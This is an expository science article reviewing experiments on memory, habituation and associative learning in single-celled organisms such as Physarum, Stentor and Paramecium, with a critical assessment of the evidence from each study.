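In all these tests the plasmodium could sense its options more or less at once. Foragers often can't, and have to feed in a place to find out how good it is. Psychologists and statisticians study this with the two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", in which a gambler chooses between two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Exploration means sampling options to learn about them, and exploitation means using the best option found so far. A gambler who exploits too early may settle on the worse machine, while one who explores for too long wastes coins on it. The best possible strategy, called the Gittins index, is known for the simplest version, in which the rates never change and switching is free, but it takes heavy calculation.

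Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, turned this into a test for *Physarum*. They placed 25 milligrams of plasmodium between two arms, each a row of 31 one-millimetre blocks of agar, the jelly on which laboratories grow microbes. Some blocks contained oats and others were blank. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to two days. The arm whose end the cell reached first counted as its choice.

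When both arms were equally good, the cells explored them equally. When one arm had four evenly spaced food blocks and the other had eight, the cells explored about seven blocks on each arm and then advanced almost entirely along the richer one. When the food was scattered at random, they explored for longer, about eleven blocks. In many of these runs the poorer arm offered more food at the start, yet most cells still ended up on the richer arm, so they were not committing to the first good find. They also chose the richer arm when the arms had eleven and sixteen food blocks, and when both had the same number of food blocks but one arm's blocks contained more oats.

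The team then asked which decision rule best predicted each move, and compared ten. They ranged from "keep going the way you last went" to the Gittins index. The best fit was a rule called Relative Successes:

P(right) = A_R / (A_R + A_L)

Here P(right) is the probability that the next move is to the right. A_R and A_L are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and left, each with one added so that neither starts at zero. A cell that has found three on the right and one on the left would go right with a probability of 4/6, or 67 per cent. Another find on the right would raise this to 5/7, or 71 per cent. The rule works without a separate instruction to stop exploring, because each find on an arm makes the cell more likely to return there and find more. In simulations the rule did almost as well as the best possible strategy.

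The obvious simpler explanation, that the cell just smelled whether the next block held food, fitted the bandit results poorly. Unlike the maze, the bandit experiment therefore shows that the cell's choice depends on a running total of finds made over many hours, whereas the bacterium's comparison spans seconds.

It is less clear that the cell remembers those finds. A plasmodium is long enough to stay in contact with food it found hours ago, so the "total" may be only the amount of food it is touching and the thickness of the tubes on that side. Reid and colleagues point out that the cell could follow the rule by reinforcing its better-fed regions locally, without a central tally. Removing the food behind the advancing cell would help to separate the two explanations.

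The result also does not show learning from one test to the next, because each plasmodium was tested only once. Birds and fish get better at bandit problems with practice, but the team credited the plasmodium's performance to evolution. *Physarum* does get used to the bitter substance quinine, as the next section describes. Relative Successes was the best of ten candidate rules, but the cell may follow a different one, and the evidence for it comes from one study of one commercially supplied stock.

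The rule resembles what psychologists call the matching law, the finding that pigeons, rats and people often divide their responses between options in proportion to the rewards each has brought. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* (2025), a review that covers slime moulds alongside insect colonies and flocks of birds, raises the question of whether evolution has arrived at similar functional designs with and without neurons, though the similarity between these rules is not enough to settle it.

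### A memory left on the ground

As it crawls, *Physarum* leaves a trail of translucent slime, and it avoids ground that has slime on it. The trail gives it at least one record of its past that does not depend on where its body lies. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) offered plasmodia a fork with the same food at the end of each branch. When one branch had slime on it, 39 of 40 took the clean one. When both had slime, the cells showed no preference.

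Next the team borrowed a test from robotics. They placed a U-shaped barrier between the cell and a source of sugar, so that the sugar's scent drew the cell into a dead end. To escape, it had to move away from the scent for a while. Half of the 48 plasmodia crossed clean agar, and the rest crossed agar already covered in slime from other plasmodia, which hid their own trails. Within 120 hours, 96 per cent of the cells on clean agar reached the sugar, against 33 per cent of those on slime. The successful cells took an average of 57 hours with a usable trail and 75 without, Reid wrote in The Conversation's *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it's been*. Cells that could not use their trails spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered as cells that could.

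The slime might have slowed the cells down or masked the smell of the sugar, but this is unlikely because, in a control experiment without the barrier, plasmodia on slime reached the sugar about as fast as those on clean agar. The barrier experiment is the most convincing evidence of memory in this section, because the researchers disabled the proposed memory and the ability it was supposed to support became much worse.

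The simple rule of avoiding its own slime trail can sometimes hinder a plasmodium. In a follow-up by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues, the trail helped in open spaces and simple mazes but not in complex ones, where a cell that had entered a long dead end was slow to go back over its own slime. A strong enough food signal overrides the avoidance. Plasmodia also respond to the condition of the cell that left the trail, avoiding ground explored by starved clones but moving towards ground explored by well-fed ones.

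The definition of cognition used here does not require an organism to keep its information inside itself, though some philosophers would hesitate to call this memory because the cell stores nothing internally. A hiker who marks trees to avoid walking in circles uses information about the past in the same way, although the hiker knows what the marks are for and the cell does not.

### Expecting the next cold spell

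Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, claim that *Physarum* can anticipate regular changes in its surroundings. They let plasmodia crawl along a narrow lane in warm, damp air. Three times, at regular intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and the cells slowed each time. The air then stayed warm and damp, but many cells slowed again when the next cold spell was due.

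The main comparison was between 43 plasmodia that had been through the three cold spells and 39 that had not. The first group's average speed dropped significantly when a fourth spell would have come. In a larger set of 121 runs with spells an hour apart, 60 per cent of the cells slowed at the expected time at least once. A plasmodium's speed fluctuates anyway, so some cells will have slowed then by chance, and the comparison of averages is stronger evidence than this percentage.

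The team also reported something like recall. Several hours later, when the rhythmic slowing had died away, a single cold spell brought it back in a third or more of the cells. This happened when the earlier spells had been an hour apart, but not when they had been 40 or 80 minutes apart. The researchers said it was unclear whether the cells could really recall anything.

They assumed that the cell contains a great many chemical cycles, each running at its own fixed pace. Their explanation needs no clock that measures intervals. Normally the cycles are out of step and cancel out. Each cold spell gives all of them the same push, and when the spells come an hour apart, cycles that take about an hour are pushed at the same point every time and fall into step. After the last spell they keep going together, so the cell keeps slowing about once an hour. Because their paces differ slightly, they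 soon drift apart and the slowing disappears. But groups of cycles with exactly the same pace stay in step, and one more push can line these groups up again.

On this account, the cell no more expects the cold than a child's swing expects the next push. The model explains why *Physarum* can track an interval of an hour, which it rarely meets in nature. Saigusa's team took this ability as a sign of a general capacity for learning, but a cell with enough rhythms would respond to almost any interval without having evolved to learn it.

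The finding needs independent replication more than any other described here. *A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium* (2009) offers a theory of the result but does not repeat the experiment. Mueller, Martin and Morawski looked for the same ability in a distantly related single-celled organism in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (2026). A positive result would make the claim more plausible for single cells in general but would not confirm the original experiment on *Physarum*.

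### Memory in the width of the tubes

Kramar and Alim reported in 2021 that a slime mould's network of tubes retains traces of where the cell has fed. Food makes the cell release a substance that softens the tube walls, and the liquid in the tubes carries it along. The tubes that receive most of it widen and then carry still more, while distant tubes shrink. The pattern of widths records the direction of the food, and Reid suggests that it can affect how the cell responds when it next meets food on the same side.

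*On Having No Head* (Baluška and Levin, 2016) cites a different sign of lasting memory. When researchers cut a plasmodium in two, the halves kept exploring in correlated ways. This is weaker evidence, because two clones taken from the same body at the same moment start with the same rhythms and hunger, and would behave alike for a while even if neither kept any record of the past.

*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (2023) defines learning as a change in a system's internal state after a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in its response to that same stimulus. Widened tubes are a change in internal state, but to demonstrate learning, researchers must also show that they cause the cell to choose differently later.

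Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, sent plasmodia through a series of five forks, with an oat flake at the end of the left branch at each of the first four. In 50 runs, the cells went left 79 per cent of the time at the second and third forks and 71 per cent at the fourth. The team described them as quick learners, but the cells could simply have sensed the flake each time. Only the fifth fork, which had no food, tested memory alone, and there 41 per cent went left, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggested that the cells may have been full by then.

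## Changing a response with experience: habituation in single cells

A direct way to test for learning is to repeat a stimulus and see whether the response changes. Jennings did this with *Stentor roeseli*, which usually lives anchored to debris in ponds. He squirted it repeatedly with water carrying carmine, a red powder. At first the cell bent away. When more powder came, it reversed the beat of its cilia, which pushed the water away from its mouth. Next it contracted, and if the powder kept coming, it let go of its anchor and swam off.

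In 1967 Reynierse and Walsh tried to repeat Jennings's work. They could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim. Their cells swam away as soon as the carmine arrived. Unlike Jennings, they had also turned the experiment into a test of conditioning, with a needle prod as the signal for carmine. Reynierse wrote that Jennings's account "makes good reading" but that nobody could reproduce it, and biologists who worked on ciliates largely accepted this.

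Jeremy Gunawardena, a systems biologist at Harvard, noticed the mismatch of species decades later. According to Scientific American, his team found *S. roeseli* in an English golf course pond and ran the experiments on nights and weekends without funding. In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) report that carmine rarely had any effect in their experiments. They instead used polystyrene beads in a solution of sodium azide, a preservative, and saw all four responses Jennings had described. Few cells went through the full sequence, but the order was far from random. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first. When a cell contracted and also bent or changed its ciliary beat, the contraction came later in 40 of 44 cases.

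After each contraction, a cell detached about half the time, however often it had contracted before. If a hundred cells each had an even chance of detaching after every contraction, about fifty would remain after one contraction, twenty-five after two and twelve or so after three. The real cells detached at very nearly this rate, so at this step there is no sign that a cell keeps count of its contractions.

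The earlier steps do seem to depend on what has already happened. However, the researchers could not rule out that azide built up around the cell over several pulses, in which case the cell may simply bend at a weak irritant and contract at a stronger one. They describe the sequence as decision-making, distinct from habituation. The sequence is some evidence of intelligence in the modest sense used here, since the cell tries other ways of escaping an irritant when one fails. Nobody tested whether going through the sequence changes how the cell responds the next time, so it is not evidence of learning.

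### Telling habituation from fatigue and a dulled sensor

*S. coeruleus* does the opposite under repeated gentle taps and responds less and less. To distinguish habituation from fatigue or a dulled sensor, psychologists use a list of its characteristics that Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer drew from animal experiments in 1966. The list now has ten entries, four of which matter most for single cells.

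| Hallmark | What happens | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The response returns after the stimulus stops | Lasting injury |
| Specificity | The organism still responds to a different stimulus | General fatigue |
| Frequency sensitivity | Frequent stimuli make the response fade sooner and also return sooner | Fatigue, which should last longest after the most intense activity |
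| Faster relearning, or potentiation | After recovery, the response fades sooner in a second series | Any account in which recovery removes every trace of the first series |

David Wood tested many of these on *S. coeruleus* in 1969. Fatigue is the easier explanation to reject because, as Rajan and Marshall (2024) point out in *Cellular cognition*, habituated cells still contract at a hard tap or a flash of light. Repeated hard taps also prevent habituation, although fatigue should set in soonest under the stimulus that makes the cell contract most. Wood also found that habituation depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on how often the cell had contracted.

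A loss of sensitivity to touch is harder to rule out, because a cell with a blunted touch sensor could still respond to light or to a hard tap. Wood's electrical recordings point to a change in the sensor. A tap opens channels in the membrane and causes a small change in voltage. If the change is large enough, it triggers a bigger pulse that lets in calcium, which makes the cell contract. During habituation the first voltage change shrank while the bigger pulse stayed almost the same, so the cell had altered the channels that detect the tap.

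Two of Wood's findings suggest that habituation in *Stentor* is more than the sensor wearing out with use. Stimulating one region of the surface habituated the whole cell, so something must have carried the effect to channels that had not been stimulated. Weak taps also habituated cells faster than strong ones, whereas wear would presumably be faster under strong taps. The change itself is in the sensor, so habituation in *Stentor* differs from sensory adaptation in how the cell controls that change.

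### Gradual in a population, sudden in a cell

Wood's curves showed the average of many cells and fell smoothly. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, followed cells one by one in Wallace Marshall's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They used an electromagnet to jolt a dish once a minute and recorded which cells contracted. The average again fell smoothly, but 20 of the 22 cells analysed in the main experiment switched abruptly from contracting at most jolts to contracting at few, and none showed a second abrupt change. The average curve was smooth because the cells switched at different times.

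The team modelled each cell as having two states, responsive and unresponsive, with a fixed chance of switching from the first to the second between taps. In this model, most cells should switch early and fewer and fewer later on, and the observed switching times fitted this pattern. A fixed chance also means that earlier taps bring a cell no closer to switching. Under much harder taps, however, the switches bunched between the fifth and tenth taps, which suggests that several hidden steps have to finish before the visible one. Under gentle taps, data from 44 cells fitted the two-state model better than a gradual decline but did not rule out a gradual decline.

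Forgetting depended on time in an unexpected way. Habituated cells almost never became responsive again in the minute between taps, but 90 per cent did when the researchers stopped tapping for 15 minutes. Rajan and colleagues compared this with a watchdog timer, a device that resets whenever a signal arrives and acts only when the signals stop. Taps 1.2 seconds apart habituated cells within two and a half minutes, at least ten times faster than taps a minute apart, although the cells needed more taps. Unlike the slime moulds that slowed when a cold spell was due, the cells did not anticipate the next stimulus. When the researchers left out a tap, no cell contracted at the moment it was due.

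### A memory that fills and leaks

In the standard model of habituation, the leaky integrator, each stimulus adds a fixed amount to a stored quantity that decays continuously, and the larger that quantity, the weaker the response. In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, the quantity is the amount of a repressor, a protein that blocks the gene for the response. A pulse of the stimulus makes the cell produce more repressor, which then decays slowly. The methyl groups that *E. coli* uses in chemotaxis serve as a similar running total.

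Let *m* be the memory just before a tap, *s* the amount that each tap adds, and *d* the fraction that survives until the next tap. Then the memory just before the next tap, *m′*, is

m′ = d × (m + s)

and a simple rule for the response is

response = 1 / (1 + m)

so an empty memory gives a response of 1, or 100 per cent. In this example with invented numbers, each tap adds 0.5 and the memory loses a fifth of its contents every minute. With taps a minute apart, *d* is 0.8. With taps three minutes apart, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51.

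| Tap | Memory before the tap (taps 1 minute apart) | Response (1 minute apart) | Response (3 minutes apart) | Response in a second series, if each tap now adds 1.0 (1 minute apart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 71% | 80% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 58% | 72% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 51% | 69% | 34% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 46% | 67% | 30% |

A single leaky memory therefore explains why the response fades, why it returns after a rest and why it fades more under frequent taps. But the model predicts slower recovery after frequent stimuli, while animals recover faster. Just after the fifth tap, the memory is at 1.68 if the taps came a minute apart and 0.99 if they came three minutes apart. It takes about 13 minutes to drain to 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

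It also fails to explain faster relearning. Once the memory has fully decayed, the cell is in exactly the state it was in before the first tap, so the second series must repeat the first. If the memory has only partly decayed, the second series starts lower on the same curve and follows it from there. The cell does not learn faster from the same starting point in either case.

The psychologist John Staddon showed in the 1990s that a chain of leaky integrators with different rates of leakage can reproduce the speed of recovery. A chain can also produce faster relearning. Suppose the first memory feeds a second one that drains much more slowly, and the second raises the amount each tap adds to the first. After a rest, the first memory is empty and the response is back at 100 per cent, but the second memory is still partly full. If it doubles what each tap adds, the response falls as shown in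 the last column of the table.

In 2024, Eckert and colleagues built a chain of this kind from two common types of biochemical circuit. According to Rajan and Marshall, it reproduced frequency sensitivity, recovery and faster relearning, but not specificity or dishabituation (the return of a faded response after a different stimulus).

### Evidence for a second, slower memory

Wood reported that *Stentor* habituates faster to a second series of stimuli than to the first, and Marshall's laboratory has reported the same. But cells that have not fully recovered from the first series will also seem to habituate faster in the second, because they start from a lower response. Another Harvard team set out to distinguish faster relearning from incomplete recovery in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026). They gave each cell two series of 60 taps, with the taps one,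 two or three minutes apart and a rest of one, two, three or five hours between the series. They tested 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations, which yielded 144,000 records of whether a cell contracted.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the decline in each cell's chance of contracting. With taps a minute apart, a typical cell's response halved after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the response had recovered to only 70 per cent of its original level, but it then halved in 36 per cent fewer taps than before.

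Because recovery was incomplete, they compared how fast the response was falling in the two series when it was at the same level. If the cell has only one memory, a given response level always reflects the same amount of memory, so the next tap should have the same effect in both series. The effect differed in all 12 combinations. They concluded that a second memory, which does not show in the response itself, was changing how quickly the first one acted. The cells that had recovered most were no more or less likely to relearn quickly, which also suggests two processes.

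Some of the results are less secure. Cells that habituated slowly in the first series sped up most in the second, which the team took as a sign that the first series builds up the slower memory. But overestimating the time a cell needed in the first series would also exaggerate its improvement, so chance alone could produce part of this pattern. The comparison at equal response levels also relies on the fitted curves. One peer reviewer, who had long suspected that the relearning effect was only incomplete recovery, found the new analysis convincing but noticed odd results for taps every two minutes with a one-hour rest. The team traced these to the shape of the fitted curve. The second reviewer found the analysis of relearning hard to follow. The faster relearning seemed to fade over longer rests, but the team has promised to make this claim more tentative.

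The study also tested the prediction about recovery. An hour after the last tap, cells tapped every minute had regained 70 per cent of their initial response, those tapped every two minutes 47 per cent, and those tapped every three minutes 33 per cent. Animals recover in the same order, which is the reverse of what a single leaky memory would produce. However, 60 taps take three times as long when they are three minutes apart as when they are one minute apart, so the cells that recovered most slowly had also been trained for longest.

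Recovery was also much slower than in the UCSF experiment, in which most cells recovered within 15 minutes. The laboratories used different devices and numbers of taps, so there is not yet a single estimate of how long *Stentor* takes to forget. The results agreed more closely on the step-like switch, which was sharp when taps came a minute apart and more gradual at longer intervals.

### How the cell stores it

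In neurons, lasting memories usually require new proteins. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) gave *Stentor* cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that block protein production. They expected the cells to learn less well, but the cells habituated faster and remembered for longer.

Marshall and Rajan had already proposed a model that fits this result. In it, the receptors that detect taps become inactive or are broken down after repeated taps, and the response returns as the cell makes new receptors. A cell that cannot make proteins cannot replace the receptors, so it would forget more slowly. An older finding that *Spirostomum*, another ciliate, habituates even without its nucleus also suggests that the memory lies outside the genes.

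Further drug experiments suggested that calcium and phosphate tags on proteins are involved in habituation. Extra calcium in the water improved habituation, while drugs that block kinases or phosphatases, the enzymes that add and remove these tags, impaired it. The drug KN-93, which blocks CaMKII, a calcium-activated kinase involved in animal learning, made habituation slower and weaker. But KN-93 also blocks some calcium channels, so its effect does not prove that CaMKII is responsible. Exploratory searches for genes and proteins that change during learning produced candidates but not a complete pathway.

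Habituated cells also passed their reduced response on to their daughters. This can be described more simply as each daughter getting a share of the altered receptors in the parent's membrane, though UCSF's account calls it passing on knowledge. Marshall suggested in the same account that brain cells may have borrowed the mechanism from earlier cells that learned on their own. The molecules shared by the two kinds of cell are only modest support for this, since they have many other functions.

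*Stentor* learns by the definition that experimenters apply to animals. Its response to a particular stimulus fades with experience and recovers, and its history affects how fast the response fades the next time, even though all this happens through changes in a sensor. This is the simplest kind of learning because it involves only one stimulus. Other experiments use paired taps to test whether the cell can link two stimuli.

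### Slime moulds that get used to quinine

*Physarum* habituates over days. Audrey Dussutour's laboratory in Toulouse tested this with a bridge of agar that a plasmodium had to cross each day to reach food. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms* (2016), Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour put quinine on the bridge for 140 plasmodia and caffeine for 70, and gave 200 others plain agar. Both are bitter and repel *Physarum*, but the doses were too low to harm it.

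On the first day, plasmodia facing plain agar began to cross after about an hour and took another hour to reach the food. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours and then took four more to cross, stretching out a thin arm to touch as little of the bridge as possible. Over five days they halved their crossing time and spread out more widely. By the sixth day their arms matched those of plasmodia on plain agar in shape and size, although they still crossed somewhat more slowly. Caffeine had a similar effect, but it mainly delayed the start of the crossing.

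On the sixth day the researchers gave some trained plasmodia the repellent they had not met before, and they avoided it as strongly as untrained ones did, so the trained cells were not just tired or hungrier. After two days of plain bridges, the aversion to quinine had returned to its original strength, while the aversion to caffeine had only partly returned. In 2023 a different team, whose work on the shape of the tube network is described above, confirmed habituation to quinine after four days of training.

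The result satisfies the two main criteria, recovery and specificity. But as with *Stentor*, specificity does not rule out a change in the sensor, because a cell whose quinine receptors had become less sensitive would still detect caffeine. Boisseau and colleagues thought the change probably occurred at the sensors. They did not vary the interval between crossings or train the cells a second time, so this experiment did not test the stronger hallmarks.

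Two slime mould plasmodia from the same stock fuse into one when they touch. Vogel and Dussutour used this in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms* (2016). They trained about 2,200 plasmodia to cross bridges containing salt, a mild repellent, and had the same number cross plain bridges. Then they fused the plasmodia in groups of two, three or four. Every combination with at least one trained plasmodium crossed a salty bridge faster than combinations with none.

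In a separate test, they fused trained and untrained plasmodia in pairs and later cut them apart. The untrained partner still avoided salt after one hour of fusion, but behaved like a trained one after three. Tubes joining the two bodies became visible after about two hours, so whatever passed between the plasmodia probably needed a working connection.

The authors call this a transfer of learned behaviour, but the experiment does not identify what was transferred. It may have been the salt itself. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* cites evidence that *Physarum* takes up the repellent during training and that keeping it inside the cell is an important part of habituation. A plasmodium that already contains salt might find a salty bridge less unusual, and fusion would give its partner some of that salt.

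Vogel and Dussutour argue against simple dilution because the effect did not rise in proportion to the share of trained plasmodia, but levelled off once about 40 per cent of the fused body came from trained cells. However, a substance whose effect levels off at a moderate dose would produce the same curve. Even so, absorbed repellent is probably not the whole explanation, because the 2023 experiments suggest that damaging or redirecting the tube network after training also alters the behaviour. In 2026, *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* still described the mechanism as poorly explored.

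*Physarum* is a less certain case of learning than *Stentor* until someone finds out how much of the effect is due to stored repellent. The stored quinine may act as a signal that changes how the cell responds, which would be closer to learning, or it may merely make the cell more tolerant of quinine, as drinking makes a person more tolerant of alcohol.

### Spaced pulses in human cells

Animals remember better after several short training sessions than after one long one. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025), nobody had seen this effect outside the nervous system until Nikolay Kukushkin and Thomas Carew of New York University looked for it in human cells. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) used two cell lines, one from a nerve-tissue tumour and one from embryonic kidney. They added a gene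 for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. The cells switch this gene on when a protein called CREB is active, and CREB also switches on genes that neurons need for lasting memories.

The "training" consisted of two drugs, given separately or together, that activate kinases involved in learning in sea slugs. Some cells received four three-minute pulses ten minutes apart, and others received one twelve-minute pulse. A day later, the cells given spaced pulses had produced more luciferase, although both groups had the same total exposure. With one of the drugs alone, a single three-minute pulse raised luciferase 29 per cent above the level in untreated cells, and four pulses raised it 391 per cent above.

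Two pulses timed to match the first and last of the four had no lasting effect, so the length of the training alone does not explain the result. A drug that blocks CREB removed the advantage of spacing. The kidney cells also responded more to spaced pulses, so the effect probably does not depend on the neuron-like features of the tumour cells.

These results show that ordinary human cells respond to the timing of a signal as well as its total amount, and that repetition makes the response fade more slowly. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a post by one of the researchers, goes further and describes a "deep continuity of learning across all cell types". The experiment does not support a claim that broad. The researchers measured how long the cells' reaction to one series of pulses lasted, using a gene they had added, and they triggered it with drugs that bypass the cells' normal receptors.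 They did not test whether the training changed how the cells responded to a later signal, which would mean waiting until the glow had faded, giving trained and untrained cells the same single pulse, and comparing their responses. A simulated circuit of a few genes in *Engineering Basal Cognition* also favours spaced pulses, so the effect alone cannot show that a cell has learned.

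## Associative learning in single cells

In habituation, a response fades because the same stimulus is repeated. In associative, or Pavlovian, conditioning, an organism comes to respond to one stimulus because it has predicted another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food without training. After a sound had regularly come before the food, they salivated at the sound too. Below, "signal" means the stimulus that predicts, like the sound, and "outcome" means what it predicts, like the food.

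Associative learning is harder for a cell than habituation. To habituate, a cell needs only some internal quantity that rises with each stimulus and falls afterwards. To learn an association, it has to keep some trace of the signal until the outcome arrives, often through a different receptor, and then change its response to that signal in particular. Neuroscientists usually explain this kind of learning by changes in synapses. Free-living cells have no synapses, so a clear case of conditioning in one would show that another mechanism can produce it. Gershman and colleagues write that, after the debates of the early twentieth century, the prevailing view was that single cells could habituate but could not learn associations.

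### Simpler explanations and how to exclude them

If an experimenter repeatedly gives a cell a vibration followed by a shock, and the cell begins to react to the vibration, the cause may be something other than associative learning. The shocks may have made the cell more reactive to all stimuli, which is called sensitisation. The training may have changed the water, for example by leaving food or waste products in it. The cell may also have had an inborn tendency to react to vibrations that did not show in the first few trials. Experimenters exclude these explanations by comparing the trained cells with others that receive the same stimuli in a different arrangement.

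| Comparison group | What the cells receive | What it excludes if they do not change |
|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | The signal, as often as the trained cells | Inborn attraction or aversion, and effects of repeating the signal |
| Outcome alone | The outcome, as often as the trained cells | Sensitisation by the outcome |
| Unpaired | Both, the same number of times but well apart | Sensitisation and most changes to the water |
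| Backward | The outcome first, then the signal | Effects of the two merely coming close together |
| Random | Both, at times that have nothing to do with each other | Anything that does not depend on prediction |
| Two signals | Two signals, only one of which comes before the outcome | A general rise in responsiveness within the same cell |

Blind scoring, in which the person judging each response does not know which group the cell belongs to, guards against observer bias. It matters a good deal here because an observer often has to decide by eye whether a cell jerked or only wobbled.

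The random group needs some explanation, since its cells sometimes receive the signal and the outcome together by chance. The psychologist Robert Rescorla proposed it in the 1960s because he thought that what matters is how much the signal changes the odds of the outcome:

contingency = P(outcome given the signal) − P(outcome without the signal)

Suppose a shock follows four vibrations in ten and never comes otherwise. The contingency is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and the vibration is a useful warning. If shocks also come in four out of ten equally long periods without a vibration, the contingency is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The cell has been through as many pairings as before, but the vibration no longer helps predict a shock. As Gallistel (2025) recounts, Rescorla used this control to show that associative learning in animals depends on the contingency and not on the pairings themselves.

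### Gelber's wire

Most early reports of conditioning in ciliates lacked control groups. In 1940 French reported that *Paramecium* became faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards, which looked like learning rewarded by escape. Hinkle and Wood tested this idea on *Stentor* in 1994 and found that the cells swam downwards increasingly often even when the exit was at the top. Other experimenters had used heat or shock as the outcome, with inconsistent results, and a critic in 1939 suspected that chemical changes in the water explained the apparent learning.

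Beatrice Gelber ran the most systematic programme. She had begun graduate study in psychology at Indiana University after her youngest child left for college, and she trained *Paramecium aurelia* while writing a thesis on muscle contraction. *Paramecium* eats bacteria, so Gelber tried to teach it that a wire meant food. In her first experiment, published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into the culture for 15 seconds, swabbing it with bacteria before every third trial. Before and after training, she dipped in a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More cells clung to it after training than before, and more than in an untrained group.

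The untrained cells had been exposed to neither the bacteria nor the repeated dips of the wire, so in a second experiment she gave another group the same series of dips with a wire that never carried food. Their behaviour did not change. An inborn attraction to the wire is therefore an unlikely explanation. But neither experiment included a group that received the bacteria when the wire was absent, so they could not show whether the food had to come with the wire.

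Gelber followed this up for a decade. In 1956 she reported that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, so they apparently found it by light. In 1958 she reported that cells kept the response for three hours if the training trials were spaced out, but not if they were close together. Animals also learn better from spaced trials. Later she found that the response could last 12 hours, several times as long as a cell takes to divide, and that it sometimes grew stronger before it faded, as animal memories can. She bred her cells to avoid sexual reproduction and self-fertilisation, because both reorganise the nucleus and she suspected that the memory was stored there.

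### Leftover food or learning?

Gelber's main critic was another psychologist, Donald Jensen, who argued that bacteria make *Paramecium* stick to surfaces, perhaps by releasing carbon dioxide. A trained culture contains more bacteria, so on his account more of its cells would cling to any wire. He showed that adding bacteria made cells attach to the bottom of a slide, but he used no wire, and Gelber could not reproduce the result. Gershman and colleagues add that extra stickiness ought to have held the cells to the slide as much as to the wire.

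Jensen also found many bacteria near the wire after training and few farther away, so on his account the cells were swimming to food that was still there. Gelber replied that she stirred the liquid between trials and that a wire with food drew more trained cells than food alone. She added that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had, in distilled water instead of culture fluid. Jensen answered that her stirring was too gentle to disperse the bacteria. He also thought that using ideas such as "approach" credited a blind filter-feeder with more than it could sense or do.

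If the cells were following chemical traces of leftover bacteria, darkness should have made little difference. But it is hard to see how a cell without anything like an image-forming eye could locate a thin wire by light, and darkness may have changed how active or sticky the cells were.

In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated the training and also found a response to the wire, although they counted cells near the wire rather than those clinging to it. When they stirred the culture vigorously right after the last trial and retested the cells, the response was gone. They concluded that stirring had dispersed the leftover food. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring spread bacteria throughout the dish, so the cells met food where there was no wire. This would have weakened the contingency between wire and food, which would also make an animal that had learned the association respond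 less.

This is possible, but the cells would have had to stop responding after a single stir, whereas animals usually need repeated experience of the outcome without the signal. Leftover food readily explains the result. James McConnell, a psychologist known for training flatworms, raised a third possibility that would also explain it, which is that the stirring itself disrupted the cells' behaviour. He pointed out that even an overtrained rat might not run its maze if somebody had just shaken it. Katz and Deterline had not checked how violent stirring affected *Paramecium* in general.

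Gelber's evidence is weaker than Gershman and colleagues suggest when they conclude that she "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning. She showed that cells behaved differently after a wire had brought food, and her critics did not show that this was an artefact. But neither side ran an unpaired control group or moved trained cells to fresh, bacteria-free liquid. Gelber's work dropped out of the literature, and reviewers who mentioned it tended to dismiss it in a line. According to The Scientist, Gershman says the idea of learning in single cells "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

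### A vibration before a shock

A better controlled experiment appeared two decades later and has attracted less attention. In *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) sealed single cells of *Paramecium caudatum* in glass tubes a centimetre long, with an electrode at each end and a loudspeaker underneath. The signal was a four-second vibration, with a shock during the last two seconds. Shock makes a *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin, the avoiding reaction that Jennings had described. The researchers counted only the reactions during the first two seconds of the vibration, before the shock began.

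Naive cells hardly ever reacted to the vibration, but the share that reacted rose reliably over ten pairings with a shock. Ten other cells received the same vibrations and shocks, but each shock came seven seconds after the vibration had ended, and their reactions did not increase. Another ten cells went through this unpaired procedure first and then had ten paired trials, during which they too began to react. Sensitisation and chemical changes in the tube cannot easily explain the difference, because the unpaired cells had received just as many shocks.

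The team then ran Rescorla's random control. Fifteen cells received a shock with every vibration, and 15 received the two at independent times, so they sometimes coincided. The first group reacted much more, during training and afterwards, when the vibrations came without shocks. Reactions faded once the shocks stopped and returned when the pairing resumed, so the training had not damaged the cells or tired them out.

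In the last experiment, each cell received vibrations of two alternating frequencies, only one of which came with a shock. Cells came to react more to that frequency but not to the other. The order of the trials makes this result more persuasive, because the harmless vibration always came on the trial after a shock, when any lingering sensitivity should have been greatest. But the researchers acknowledged that a cell that merely reacted on every second trial would produce the same pattern. They thought this unlikely because cells in the unpaired group had shown no sign of learning when they were safe.

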